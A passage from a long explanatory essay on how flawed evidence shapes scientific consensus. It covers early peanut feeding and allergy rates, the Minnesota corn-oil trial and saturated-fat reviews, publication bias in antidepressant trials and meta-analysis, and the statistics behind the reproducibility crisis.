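| Any food allergy | After 2017 guidelines | One year | 1.46% | 0.93% | 36% |

The rates are higher with two years of observation because doctors had more time to make a diagnosis. HCPLive's *Early Peanut Introduction Guidelines Linked to Drop in Food Allergy Rates* (2025) mistakenly gives the last decrease in the table as 28.6 percent, but the rates it quotes imply 36 percent.

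The researchers' employer, Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, says that early feeding would prevent one food allergy for about every 200 infants exposed to allergenic foods. That figure matches the fall in any food allergy among all the children in the study (0.53 percentage points, or one in 189), regardless of what they ate. It does not measure the effect on infants who ate peanut early, because the records do not show which infants did. According to Chappell (2025), reporting for NPR, the researchers also acknowledged that diagnostic codes are not the same as actual allergies.

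Other details suggest that something besides peanut feeding changed. The guidelines of the time were about peanut, yet milk allergy fell by 45 percent, while egg allergy barely fell. When the researchers modeled diagnoses over time, the drop in peanut allergy after the guidance was small and not statistically significant. Hugh Sampson, an allergist who supports early feeding, told Allergic Living that better diagnosis and less overdiagnosis may have contributed to the decline. He also noted that two larger and more rigorous studies, in Australia and Sweden, found no significant fall in peanut allergy after similar changes in advice.

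By a rough calculation, early feeding could explain much of the 43 percent fall, but probably not all of it. If eating peanut in the first year cut every child's risk by 81 percent, as in LEAP, and the share of infants who eat it rose from 28 to 59 percent, peanut allergy would fall by about 32 percent. This estimate is generous, because many parents start later or serve peanut less often than LEAP required, and the 59 percent comes from a survey taken after most of the children in the study had passed infancy. LEAP is still the best evidence for early feeding, and the national figures add little to it.

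### Three separate claims about fat

The peanut advice rested on a single claim that one good trial could test. The older advice about fat included several claims, and some have held up better than others. US guidelines used to recommend limiting total fat, saturated fat and dietary cholesterol. Total fat is all the fat in a person's diet. Saturated fat is found in large amounts in butter, cheese and fatty meat. Dietary cholesterol is the cholesterol in foods such as egg yolks, as distinct from the cholesterol in a person's blood.

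The advice to limit total fat and dietary cholesterol has failed, at least as general advice for preventing heart disease. US guidelines stopped treating either as a major concern in 2015, according to *Dietary fats* (Veerman, 2016). The largest trial of a low-fat diet was part of the Women's Health Initiative, the US project that also tested hormone therapy. The trial found no reduction in deaths from cardiovascular disease, according to the nutrition researcher Tom Sanders in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to systematic review study looking at saturated fat intake* (2025). The women ate less of both saturated and unsaturated fat, and replaced much of it with carbohydrate. Food labels have been slower to change than the guidelines. When the US Food and Drug Administration redesigned its nutrition label in 2016, it kept recommended daily values for total fat and cholesterol.

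The advice on saturated fat is harder to judge. It comes from the diet-heart hypothesis, which holds that saturated fat raises cholesterol in the blood and that this causes heart disease. Polyunsaturated fat, plentiful in many vegetable oils, lowers blood cholesterol and so should protect the heart. In 1961 the American Heart Association advised people who had had a heart attack to eat less saturated fat and a little more polyunsaturated fat. According to *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence*, no randomized trial had yet tested whether this change reduced heart disease in these patients. Doctors were relying on blood cholesterol as a surrogate, as with the extra heartbeats in CAST. Short feeding experiments had shown that the type of fat affected it, and population studies had linked it to heart disease.

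Once the advice was official, it may have helped produce evidence in its own favor. Veerman suggests that health-conscious people started eating polyunsaturated fats because experts recommended them. If so, the same healthy adopter effect that partly hid the danger of front sleeping would here exaggerate a benefit.

### The Minnesota Coronary Experiment

The Minnesota Coronary Experiment was a randomized trial large enough to look like a serious test of the diet-heart hypothesis. Ancel Keys, the hypothesis's best-known advocate, was one of its two leaders. It ran from 1968 to 1973 in six state mental hospitals and a nursing home, where the researchers could control every meal. In total, 9,423 participants received their assigned diet, and neither they nor the staff knew which diet it was.

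The experimental diet replaced the hospitals' usual fats with corn oil and corn-oil margarine. This cut saturated fat from 18.5 to 9.2 percent of calories and raised linoleic acid, the main omega-6 polyunsaturated fat, from about 3.4 to 13.2 percent. Among patients who stayed on the diets for at least a year, blood cholesterol fell by 13.8 percent on the corn-oil diet and 1 percent on the control diet. The corn-oil diet lowered cholesterol as the hypothesis predicted, but the patients assigned to it did not live longer.

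The researchers published some of these results in 1989, 16 years after the trial ended, although it is often said that they never did. They reported no difference between the groups in cardiovascular events, cardiovascular deaths or total deaths. By then, Americans had been receiving official advice to eat less saturated fat for more than a decade. Other planned analyses, including results by age group, the relation between changes in cholesterol and death, and autopsy findings, stayed unpublished until Ramsden, Zamora and colleagues (2016), in *Re-evaluation of the traditional diet-heart hypothesis*, recovered data from old magnetic tapes, paper files and a 1981 master's thesis. A 2024 correction to the paper replaced an outdated link to the thesis and changed no results.

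The most striking new finding was that patients whose cholesterol fell furthest were more likely to die. Each drop of 30 milligrams per deciliter was associated with a 22 percent higher risk of death (95 percent confidence interval 14 to 32 percent). This finding is observational, because the researchers had assigned patients to diets, not to changes in cholesterol, so it doesn't prove that the corn oil was harmful. The link was about as strong in the control group, whose diet had hardly changed their cholesterol, and it was absent among people under 65. Serious illness could produce the same pattern, because it can both lower cholesterol and cause death. The link remained after Ramsden and colleagues adjusted for changes in weight and blood pressure, which are signs of frailty, but those two measures would miss many illnesses.

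The autopsies are also hard to interpret. Pathologists found evidence of a heart attack in 31 of 76 people on the corn-oil diet (41 percent) and 16 of 73 on the control diet (22 percent). But the files for 146 of the 295 people autopsied are missing, and Ramsden and colleagues call the result provisional.

The Harvard epidemiologist Walter Willett dismissed the trial as a "historical footnote" in his response to the *BMJ*. He objected mainly that the patients did not stay on the diets long enough. Hospitals were discharging psychiatric patients in large numbers at the time, so three-quarters of the participants left within a year and only 17 percent remained after two. Follow-up averaged about 15 months, but the original researchers had thought a benefit would take at least three years to appear. In an interview for The Nutrition Source's *Research Review*, Willett added that the diet did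 not resemble anything Americans ate. The kitchens had made imitation milk, cheese and meat with corn oil, so the diet contained very little omega-3, another polyunsaturated fat that may protect the heart.

He also suspects that the corn-oil margarine contained harmful trans fats, which form when manufacturers harden vegetable oil. This objection is weaker, because the ordinary margarines and shortenings in the control diet were also rich in trans fats.

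The short exposure does make the trial poor evidence against a benefit that takes years to build up, but it is better evidence against a large benefit within the first year or two. To support a benefit, Willett argues that deaths from coronary heart disease in the US have fallen by more than 60 percent since the 1960s while Americans roughly doubled their intake of linoleic acid, and that the change in fats was probably the most important cause. But smoking fell and medical treatment improved over the same decades, and researchers cannot use a national trend to separate these effects.

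A smaller trial also went against the hypothesis. In the Sydney Diet Heart Study, 458 men who had recently had heart trouble either switched to safflower oil and margarine or received no specific advice. After a median of 39 months, 17.6 percent of the safflower group had died, compared with 11.8 percent of the others, according to *Saturated fats, dairy foods and cardiovascular health*. Ramsden and colleagues pooled the Minnesota and Sydney trials with three others that replaced saturated fat with oils rich in linoleic acid. Deaths from coronary heart disease were 13 percent higher in the groups given the oils, but the confidence interval ran from 17 percent lower to 54 percent higher, which is compatible with either a worthwhile benefit or a serious harm.

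### What larger reviews of saturated fat found

The best-known evidence for limiting saturated fat is *Effect of cutting down on the saturated fat we eat*, a 2020 review by Cochrane, an organization that pools medical trials. It covers 15 trials with about 56,000 participants. People who reduced their saturated fat had 17 percent fewer cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes (confidence interval 2 to 30 percent). The larger the reduction in saturated fat, the larger the benefit, as one would expect if the fat caused the events. But the review found little or no effect on deaths. The reviewers accepted only trials that lasted at least two years, which excluded the Minnesota experiment.

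Critics say that the 17 percent depends on which trials the reviewers included. *Dietary Saturated Fats and Health* points out that the result was no longer statistically significant when the reviewers counted only trials that had reduced saturated fat. This is a fair warning, but leaving out trials widens the confidence interval, so a loss of significance doesn't mean the effect disappeared. *Saturated Fat Restriction for Cardiovascular Disease Prevention*, a meta-analysis that used stricter criteria, found no significant benefit. It objects that one of the trials the reviewers included was designed to study sun-damaged skin in patients with skin cancer.

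In December 2025, Steen, Klatt and colleagues, in *Effect of Interventions Aimed at Reducing or Modifying Saturated Fat Intake*, reviewed 17 trials with 66,337 participants. Every estimate favored eating less saturated fat, but all four of these intervals include the possibility of no effect:

| Outcome | Change in risk | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 4% lower | 12% lower to 6% higher |
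| Cardiovascular death | 7% lower | 23% lower to 11% higher |
| Nonfatal heart attack | 14% lower | 30% lower to 6% higher |
| Stroke | 17% lower | 42% lower to 19% higher |

When people replaced saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat, nonfatal heart attacks fell by 25 percent, with a confidence interval (1 to 42 percent) that just excludes no effect. The American College of Cardiology summarized the review for its members under a headline stating that reducing saturated fat may reduce mortality. The summary gave the estimates without their confidence intervals.

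Steen and colleagues concluded that eating less saturated fat for five years does little or nothing for people at low risk of heart disease but may matter for people at high risk. The difference comes mostly from their starting risk. Cutting heart attacks by 14 percent prevents about 3 per 1,000 people if 2 percent would otherwise have one, and 14 per 1,000 if 10 percent would. Steen and colleagues set 10 per 1,000 as the smallest important reduction in nonfatal events.

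This is easier to reconcile with the Cochrane review than it first appears. The review reported that cutting saturated fat for about four years prevented one event for every 56 people without cardiovascular disease. But if the reduction is 17 percent, about one in ten of those people would otherwise have had an event in that time. Many healthy people today have a much lower risk.

Nita Forouhi, an epidemiologist at Cambridge, told the Science Media Centre that five years may be too short to detect a benefit in low-risk people. Heart disease develops over decades, so a small benefit over five years could grow over a lifetime, but no trial has lasted long enough to show this. She also objected that by far the largest trial in the review, the Women's Health Initiative, was designed to reduce total fat. Sanders added that most of the other trials date from the 1960s and 1970s, when people got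 18 to 20 percent of their calories from saturated fat, compared with 11 to 13 percent now. People today have less saturated fat to cut, so researchers can observe only smaller differences between diets.

### Official advice since January 2026

The Dietary Guidelines for Americans for 2025–2030, released in January 2026, kept the limit on saturated fat at 10 percent of calories. They also promoted foods rich in it, including red meat and full-fat dairy, and listed butter and beef tallow as cooking options. The official website, USDA and HHS's *America's New Dietary Guidelines*, puts protein, dairy and "healthy fats" in a single group. On 2,000 calories a day, the limit is about 22 grams of saturated fat. Three cups of whole milk and a tablespoon of butter contain about 21 grams, which leaves almost none for meat, cheese or other food. People can follow both parts of the advice only if they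 eat small amounts of the promoted foods or choose leaner versions.

Some specialists have not followed the government. The National Lipid Association, a US society for specialists in cholesterol disorders, still recommends plant oils for people at risk of heart disease (Halpern 2026, *Butter, Beef Tallow, and LDL*). The evidence for this part of the older advice has held up best. Replacing saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat reliably lowers blood cholesterol, as it did even in the Minnesota experiment, and it probably prevents some heart attacks in people at high risk.

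Researchers still disagree about whether healthy people gain much from eating less saturated fat, and whether the limit should be the same for every food. Forouhi argues that saturated fat in yogurt and cheese affects health differently from saturated fat in red or processed meat. *Foods to Prevent Cardiometabolic Disease* likewise argues for judging whole foods instead of a single nutrient. If these arguments are right, one limit for all foods is too crude, but evidence in favor of yogurt would not show that beef tallow is safe.

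Now that official bodies disagree, Americans' choices of fat may diverge, giving researchers more variation to study. But observational studies of those choices could mislead again, and Steen and colleagues call for new trials. Trials that test whether healthy people benefit would have to be very large and keep people on different diets for much longer than the Minnesota experiment did.

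## How publication bias turns meta-analysis into support for an error

The leaders of the Minnesota trial of corn oil took 16 years to publish its disappointing main results, so anyone who pooled the trials of dietary fat in the meantime could not include those results. One missing trial may not matter much, but when researchers and journals regularly hold back disappointing results, a meta-analysis of the remaining studies can produce a very precise estimate that is wrong.

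Publication bias pushes published estimates in one direction, so pooling them reduces chance error but not the bias. Suppose each study's estimate has a standard error of 0.2 (the typical size of its chance error), and selective publication raises the average published estimate by 0.1. Pooling k equally precise studies cuts the standard error to 0.2/√k but leaves the bias at 0.1. The pooled 95 percent confidence interval then includes the true value 83 percent of the time with 4 studies, 48 percent with 16, and 2 percent with 64.

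### Antidepressant trials in the journals and in the regulator's files

Counting missing studies requires a complete list of the studies that researchers carried out, and the FDA has such a list for new drugs in the United States. Companies must register every trial they intend to use to support an application, and must report the results using the methods they specified beforehand. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants, which covered 74 trials and 12,564 patients, with the journal articles about the same trials.

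| FDA's judgment of the trial | Trials | Published, in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive, against the FDA's judgment | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| All | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

A doctor who read all the articles would have seen 48 positive trials out of 51 (94 percent), while the FDA counted 38 out of 74 (51 percent). In the 11 articles that contradicted the FDA, the main outcome named in the trial's plan had shown no significant benefit. Nine of the articles left that outcome out, and the other two gave more prominence to a better result.

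Turner and colleagues then pooled each set of results. They measured the benefit as a standardized mean difference, which is the difference between the average scores on the drug and on placebo, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The journal articles gave 0.41 (95 percent confidence interval 0.36 to 0.45), and the complete FDA data gave 0.31 (0.27 to 0.35). When Turner and colleagues used the FDA's figures for only the published trials, they got 0.37, so a little over half of the inflation came from leaving out unpublished trials and the rest came from journal articles that overstated the benefit.

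The published trials overstated the drugs' benefit, but all 12 drugs still beat placebo in the full data, according to Psychiatric News. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the unpublished trials or journals had rejected them.

Reporting has since improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals reported all 15 positive trials as positive and 7 of the 15 others (47 percent) as not positive. For the older drugs, the latter share was 11 percent (4 of 37 by the later paper's count, 3 of 36 by the earlier one's). The inflation of the pooled effect fell from 0.10 to 0.05, and for the two newest drugs it was close to zero. In 2005, journal editors began to require advance registration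 of trials, and a 2007 law required companies to post results. These rules probably explain much of the improvement, but the comparison covers only four drugs, and lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants could have had the same effect.

Pooling itself can hide a negative result, as one of the newer cases shows. Two trials of the drug desvenlafaxine failed by the FDA's standard. The company published them only as a single pooled analysis, which used a different method for patients who dropped out and reported a significant benefit. Pooling the results in the FDA's files gives an effect of 0.10, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.28.

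### How a false claim can become an accepted fact

The antidepressants did have some effect. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2018) examines how the same kind of filter affects a false claim. In its model, researchers test one claim repeatedly until readers either accept it as fact or reject it.

Each test is either positive or negative. If the claim is false, a test is positive with probability α, the false-positive rate. If the claim is true, a test is negative with probability β, so statistical power is 1 − β. Researchers publish every positive result but only a share ρ of the negative ones. Among published tests of a false claim, the share that are positive is then

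w = α / [α + (1 − α)ρ]

Readers see only the published tests. They know α and β, and they update their belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, but they ignore the filter. A positive result multiplies their odds that the claim is true by (1 − β)/α, and a negative result multiplies them by β/(1 − α). With a 5 percent false-positive rate and 80 percent power, a positive result multiplies the odds by 16 and a negative one divides them by 4.75. On a logarithmic scale these are steps of +2.77 and −1.56, so the average change in belief for each published test of a false claim is

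drift = 2.77w − 1.56(1 − w)

If researchers publish everything, w is 5 percent, the drift is −1.34, and readers soon stop believing the false claim. The drift becomes positive when w exceeds 36 percent, which happens when researchers publish fewer than 9.4 percent of negative results. If they publish 10 percent of negative results, w is 0.05/0.145, or 34 percent, and the drift is 0.956 − 1.021 = −0.065. If they publish 5 percent, w is 0.05/0.0975, or 51 percent, and the drift is 1.422 − 0.759 = +0.66, so each new paper roughly doubles readers' odds on the false claim, on average.

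The outcome also depends on how sure readers must be before they stop. Suppose they start at even odds, accept the claim when their belief in it reaches 99.9 percent, and reject it when their belief falls to 0.1 percent. The last column below shows the model's results with these thresholds.

| Negative results published | Positive share of published tests | Drift per published test | Chance that readers accept the false claim |
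|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | −1.34 | under 0.1% |
| 20% | 21% | −0.66 | about 6% |
| 10% | 34% | −0.065 | about 42% |
| 5% | 51% | +0.66 | about 91% |

So 9.4 percent is not a safe limit, because just above it the drift is so weak that the outcome depends on chance, and readers accept the false claim nearly half the time.

Demanding more evidence doesn't help either. If journals publish 5 percent of negative results and readers accept a claim at only 90 percent belief (and reject it at 10 percent), they accept the false claim about 73 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent under the stricter standard. With lax standards, a couple of early negative papers can by luck lead readers to reject the claim before publication bias has had time to raise their belief in it, which is less likely when rejection takes more evidence. Nissen and colleagues don't treat this as a reason for lax standards,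 since that amounts to advising people to pay less attention to evidence when it is biased.

Readers who knew that only 5 percent of negative results are published would judge the evidence much better. They would multiply their odds by only 1.9 for each published positive result and divide them by about 39 for each published negative one. The literature still contains useful information, but readers who take it at face value give far too much weight to the positive papers. In practice, readers seldom know what share of negative results is published.

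Publication bias alone would produce this result only after many wasted experiments. If only 5 percent of negative results were published, researchers would run about ten experiments for every one they published. Readers would typically need about ten published tests to reach the acceptance threshold, which means around a hundred experiments, nearly all of them negative. That is conceivable for cheap laboratory studies but not for large clinical trials. Far fewer experiments would be wasted if flexible analysis raised the actual false-positive rate to 25 percent while readers still assumed 5 percent, because readers' confidence in the false claim would then tend to rise whenever fewer than 59 percent of negative results were published.

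Nissen and colleagues cite the antidepressant trials, where 3 of 24 negative trials were published as negative, about 13 percent of the rate for positive trials. If questionable trials also count as negative, the figure is 3 of 36, or about 9 percent of the positive rate. Both percentages are near the point where the drift changes sign, and neither includes the harm done by the 11 negative or questionable trials that were published as positive. Selective publication may also have produced support for a false claim in research on extrasensory perception. Meta-analyses have sometimes found apparently positive evidence for the ability, and *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* (2026) describes selective reporting as a more plausible explanation than a real effect.

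The model leaves out some ways errors get corrected. A negative result becomes more interesting once everyone believes the claim, so it may be easier to publish. In evolutionary ecology, the first papers on whether animals prefer symmetrical mates all reported strong effects, and negative findings became more common as the idea became established. When Nissen and colleagues let the publication rate for negative results rise with belief in the claim, readers accepted far fewer false claims. Researchers may also lose interest in a false claim before anyone accepts it, and an accepted false claim may later conflict with other findings.

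### Fifteen effects measured twice

In psychology, researchers can check some pooled estimates against more reliable ones from multi-laboratory replications, in which many teams run the same preregistered experiment and report the results whatever they are. Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson (2019), in *Comparing Meta-Analyses and Pre-Registered Multiple Labs Replication Projects*, compared the two kinds of estimate on topics that had both. The version published in 2020 covered 15 topics, down from 17 in an early draft. The two estimates differed significantly in 12 of the 15. On average, the meta-analyses gave effects almost three times as large as the replications did. Kvarven and colleagues also tried three standard corrections for publication bias, but none brought the estimates much closer together.

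*Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes two more comparisons, both from later studies of infants. A meta-analysis of 34 studies put infants' preference for the sing-song speech that adults use with babies at 0.67 standard deviations. A replication with 2,329 infants in 67 laboratories found 0.35, so the preference was real but about half as strong. Another meta-analysis concluded that about two-thirds of infants prefer a character who helps others to one who hinders them. In a replication by 37 laboratories, 49.34 percent chose the helper, close to the 50 percent expected if infants had no preference.

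Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022) replied to Kvarven and colleagues in *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*. They pointed out that across the 15 topics, the meta-analysis and replication estimates had a correlation of 0.72 (95 percent confidence interval 0.32 to 0.90). Topics with larger effects in the meta-analyses tended to have larger effects in the replications too, which would not happen if the published studies were all false positives.

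This is a good argument against ignoring meta-analyses, but it doesn't make their estimates accurate. Estimates can correlate perfectly with the true effects and still all be three times too large. The line Lewis and colleagues fitted to the 15 pairs predicts that a pooled effect of 0.4 will shrink to about 0.14 in a large replication, and one slightly above 0.2 to zero. Fifteen points are too few to make this a reliable rule, but a modest pooled effect in this kind of literature is weak evidence that there is any effect.

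### Correcting for studies that nobody can see

Statisticians have been devising corrections for publication bias for more than 40 years, according to *Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025). Most of these corrections rely on signs in the published studies that others are missing.

A funnel plot shows each study's effect against its standard error. Large studies cluster near the average, while small ones scatter widely on both sides, so the points should form a symmetrical funnel. Small studies need large effects to be statistically significant, so if nonsignificant studies go unpublished, the small studies with small effects will be missing and the funnel will have a gap on one side. The trim-and-fill method fills the gap with mirror-image studies. PET-PEESE fits a line or curve relating effect to standard error and uses it to estimate the effect that a study with no chance error would have.

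These methods assume that small studies would show the same average effect as large ones if all results were published. Small studies sometimes find larger effects for other reasons, such as sicker patients or closer supervision of treatment. The methods can also miss bias that exists. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* plotted Turner's published trials and found no such asymmetry for any of the 12 drugs, although the FDA's files prove that the bias was there. A likely reason is that the trials were similar in size, with a median of 153 patients for published trials and 146 for unpublished ones, so the plot could show few contrasts between small and large trials.

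A selection model instead describes the filter itself. The analyst assumes a shape, usually a bell curve, for the spread of true effects across studies, and calculates how many nonsignificant results there should be. The analyst then uses the shortfall to estimate how much more likely significant results were to appear, and adjusts the average to correct for this. The method requires a fairly large number of studies, and the answer can be wrong if the true effects don't follow the assumed curve.

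Methods for detecting and correcting publication bias often disagree, so a researcher could probably find one that supports a preferred conclusion. Psychologists have long debated ego depletion, the idea that exerting self-control uses up a limited supply of it. For the same ego depletion studies, PET gives an effect of about zero and a selection model gives 0.33, according to Replication Index's *Assumption Checking Prevents Assumption Hacking in Multiverse Meta-Analyses* (2025). *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* notes that no correction does well under all simulated conditions. In *A Meta‐Analysis of the Effects of Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation*, which covers experiments on whether weak electrical currents through the scalp affect anger and aggression, a standard test found no significant funnel asymmetry (p = 0.68), while a selection model found significant bias (p = 0.002).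 Trim-and-fill added eight studies, which made the estimated effect larger.

Lewis and colleagues calculated what the worst possible filter would do, rather than estimating the actual one. If significant results in the expected direction were five times as likely to appear as others, counting each of the other results five times would undo the bias. For example, if eight of ten equally precise published studies are significant with an average effect of 0.5, and two are nonsignificant with an average of 0.1, the plain average is 0.42 and the fivefold correction lowers it to 0.28. In the worst case the filter is infinitely strong, and correcting for it means averaging only the two nonsignificant studies, which gives an estimate of 0.1.

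Lewis and colleagues could apply this worst-case method to 13 of the 15 topics. The average estimate fell from 0.39 to 0.17, but the worst-case estimate was still larger than the replication's in 8 of the 13 and above zero in 12. They concluded that publication bias, however severe, probably cannot explain the whole gap between the meta-analyses and the replications.

They suggest that some of the difference is real. In one experiment, imagining a friendly meeting with a British Muslim made non-Muslim British students more willing to have a real one. Later studies chose groups that fitted the local setting, but 34 of the 35 replication sites, across nine countries, used Muslims. Two members of the team had also replicated a study of how people learn categories and found an effect of 0.17, against 1.49 in the original. After they removed several minor differences in method, they found an effect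 of 0.71.

But the worst-case method assumes that, among nonsignificant results, larger effects are no more likely to be reported than smaller ones. If researchers publish a result that almost reaches significance more readily than one near zero, or choose an analysis because it almost reaches significance, the nonsignificant studies are inflated too. *Meta-Analyzing the Multiverse* (Olsson-Collentine, van Aert and colleagues, 2023) showed that selective reporting can bias a meta-analysis even if no study is missing, by reanalyzing 211 samples from large replications as if researchers had been free to pick among results. The worst case also removes most of the gap on average, since the fitted line predicts a replication effect of about 0.13 where the worst-case average is 0.17. The reply has shown that one simple kind of filter doesn't fully explain the gap, but not how much of the gap is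 real.

Li and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the reply, have since tried a compromise. Because one small set of studies can't give a reliable estimate of the filter's strength, they assume a value taken from surveys of many meta-analyses and use it to decide how much extra weight to give nonsignificant studies. In simulations with strong bias, uncorrected meta-analyses overestimated more than 70 percent of later replication results, while corrected ones overestimated less than 55 percent (50 would be ideal). But the correction in these simulations used the filter's true strength, which nobody knows in practice. With the real data on helpers and hinderers, none of their methods produced 95 percent prediction intervals that contained 95 percent of the laboratories' results.

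### How much bias there is in different fields

*Footprint of publication selection bias on meta-analyses* (Bartoš, Maier and colleagues, 2022) applied such corrections to more than 68,000 meta-analyses. For each one, it started from even odds that an effect exists and calculated the updated probability with and without an adjustment for selective publication. The overestimation factor is the average reported effect divided by the average adjusted effect.

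| Field | Meta-analyses | Median probability of an effect, before adjustment | After adjustment | Overestimation factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 67,386 | 38.0% | 29.7% | 1.62 |
| Environmental sciences | 199 | 99.8% | 70.7% | 1.78 |
| Psychology | 605 | 98.9% | 55.7% | 1.39 |
| Economics | 327 | 99.9% | 29.7% | 2.16 |

Pooling estimates can compound a small bias. Bartoš and colleagues estimate that selective publication in economics inflates the evidence for an effect by a factor of only 1.15 per estimate, compared with 1.27 in psychology. But the median economics meta-analysis pools 66 estimates, and 1.15 to the 66th power is about 10,000. Their median inflation factor for a whole meta-analysis is 11,369 in economics, compared with 1.33 in medicine, where the median meta-analysis has five studies and many find no effect to begin with.

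Medicine's better result may be partly due to trial registration. It may also be because many medical meta-analyses pool outcomes such as side effects, where nobody was hoping for a positive result.

The factor of 1.39 for psychology is much smaller than the nearly threefold gap that Kvarven and colleagues found. The corrections for publication bias may be too weak, as they seemed to be in the 15 pairs. Researchers may also prefer to replicate findings they already doubt, or the replications' estimates may be too low for the reasons Lewis and colleagues give. Another survey, which Li and colleagues cite, found mild publication bias across medicine and psychology but much more in developmental psychology, though it included only five meta-analyses from that field. These surveys infer the missing studies from the published ones, so they are better for comparing fields than for measuring the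 bias in any one field.

Many researchers do not test their meta-analyses for publication bias. *What can we learn from 1,000 meta-analyses across 10 different disciplines?* examined 100 meta-analyses in business. Of these, 74 tested for publication bias, and 43 percent of those 74 reported finding it.

### When pooling has corrected an error

Meta-analysis also corrected the published picture of antidepressants. Turner and colleagues pooled trials in the usual way, but they worked from a list of trials that companies had to register before knowing the results. This gave them an independent check, because a disappointing result could not remove a trial from the list. *Effectiveness of antidepressants*, a critical review from the same year, describes the accepted view of the drugs as "upset by meta-analyses" and gives the Turner meta-analysis as its first example.

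Pooling can help without such a list if nobody has a strong reason to hide one kind of result. Nissen and colleagues point out that when researchers would be equally happy to publish a positive or a negative correlation, false positives occur in both directions and cancel out in a meta-analysis. Pooling also helps when several small studies point the same way and nobody has noticed. For example, combining the two early studies of infants' sleeping positions would have given doctors a reason to worry in 1970.

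A careful meta-analysis of published studies can at least weaken confidence in a claim. Frankenbach's doctoral dissertation in psychology describes one that examined whether people can strengthen their self-control by practicing it. The pooled effect was small and probably inflated by publication bias, and the team could not say with confidence what had caused the effect. This gave them a reason to doubt the training, but only new experiments could show whether it works.

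More than 300 journals now offer a format called Registered Reports, in which reviewers judge a study's question and methods, and editors provisionally decide whether to publish it, before the researchers collect any data. That decision therefore can't depend on the results. Turner and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the major medical journals had been slow to adopt the format.

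## Weak methods shared by whole fields: the reproducibility crisis

A field could accumulate false findings if most of its researchers used the same weak methods, even if journals published every result. Since about 2010, teams in psychology, cancer biology and other fields have repeated published studies on a large scale and often failed to get the original results. Researchers call this the reproducibility crisis.

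These fields share the habit of treating statistically significant results as real. A result usually counts as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5 percent of the time. This threshold works badly with small samples. Suppose a treatment raises scores by 0.2 standard deviations, and a team compares 50 treated people with 50 untreated ones. The standard error is 0.2, so the measured difference has to exceed 0.39 to be significant. The team has about a 17 percent chance of measuring a difference that large, and if it does, its estimate will be about twice the true effect or more. Other small studies that reach significance will exaggerate the effect in the same way, so they will seem to confirm one another.

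Flexible analysis makes it easier to get a significant result when there is no effect. A team that measures five unrelated outcomes and reports whichever is significant has a 23 percent chance of a false positive instead of 5 percent. Leaving out some patients or looking only at a subgroup can also raise the chance of a false positive. Nobody has to cheat, because each choice can seem sensible to someone who has already seen the data. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, mention researchers who followed the standard methods of their field and detected neural responses to emotional stimuli in a dead salmon.

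When a whole field uses weak methods, its studies can agree on an effect that doesn't exist. In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, Ioannidis (2005) imagines a field whose published studies link each of 60 nutrients to a 20 to 40 percent higher risk of a certain tumor, when in fact none of them affects that risk. The reported increases would measure only the bias in the studies.

### The share of positive findings that are true

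The same essay contains a formula for how far to trust a positive finding. Let R be the prior odds that a tested claim is true, which is the number of true claims researchers test for each false one. For every false claim they test, they get on average α false positives, where α is the significance threshold, and power × R true positives. Therefore

share of positive findings that are true = (power × R) / (power × R + α)

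If a field tests one true hypothesis for every ten false ones (R = 0.1) and uses a significance threshold of α = 0.05, about 41 percent of its positive findings are true at 35 percent power (0.035/0.085), and about 62 percent at 80 percent power (0.08/0.13). A positive finding is more likely to be true than false only if power × R is greater than α, which in this example requires power above 50 percent.

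These figures assume that the false-positive rate really is 5 percent. To allow for flexible analysis and selective reporting, Ioannidis adds a bias term u, the share of would-be negative results that researchers end up reporting as positive. True positives then rise to R × [power + u(1 − power)], and false positives rise to α + u(1 − α). With R = 0.1 and α = 0.05, the share of positive findings that are true becomes:

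| Power | No bias | u = 10% | u = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 32% | 18% | 12% |
| 35% | 41% | 22% | 14% |
| 80% | 62% | 36% | 20% |

A little bias can lower the share of findings that are true more than small samples do. The share is 36 percent for large studies with 10 percent bias and 41 percent for small studies with none. Even with perfect power and no chance false positives, it could not exceed R/(R + u), where R is the ratio of true to false relationships tested and u is the bias. That limit is 50 percent when both are 0.1. Collecting more data does not remove the error caused by bias, just as adding similar experts does not remove an error they share.

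Having more teams study a question can also make the claims readers hear about less reliable, if they hear only about positive results. Suppose ten unbiased teams with 35 percent power test every claim, and a claim becomes known when at least one of them gets a positive result. Only about 20 percent of the known claims will be true. Replication helps a great deal, as Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) point out in a reply. If two such teams test a claim, the share of true claims rises from 41 percent after one positive result to 83 percent after two. But with 10 percent bias in each team, the share after two positive results is only 45 percent, and it is lower still if the second team makes the same questionable choices as the first.

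The formula is sound, but its inputs are disputed. Goodman and Greenland (2007) agree that there are more false claims than many people suspect. But they call the proof that most findings are false partly circular, because the model gives so little weight to evidence that no study, or even meta-analysis, could make a strong case. Ioannidis (2007) replied that the equations work with any threshold, and that almost half of the positive findings in recent observational studies had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, which is weak evidence anyway. Neither side could measure R or u directly. The formula shows how a field could publish mostly false findings, but researchers have to repeat studies to find out whether a particular field has done so.

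### How poor methods spread

Researchers have known about the problem of small samples since at least 1962, when the psychologist Jacob Cohen published a widely cited warning about low statistical power. Smaldino and McElreath gathered 44 reviews of power in the social and behavioral sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. The average power to detect a small effect was 24 percent, and it did not rise over those five decades.

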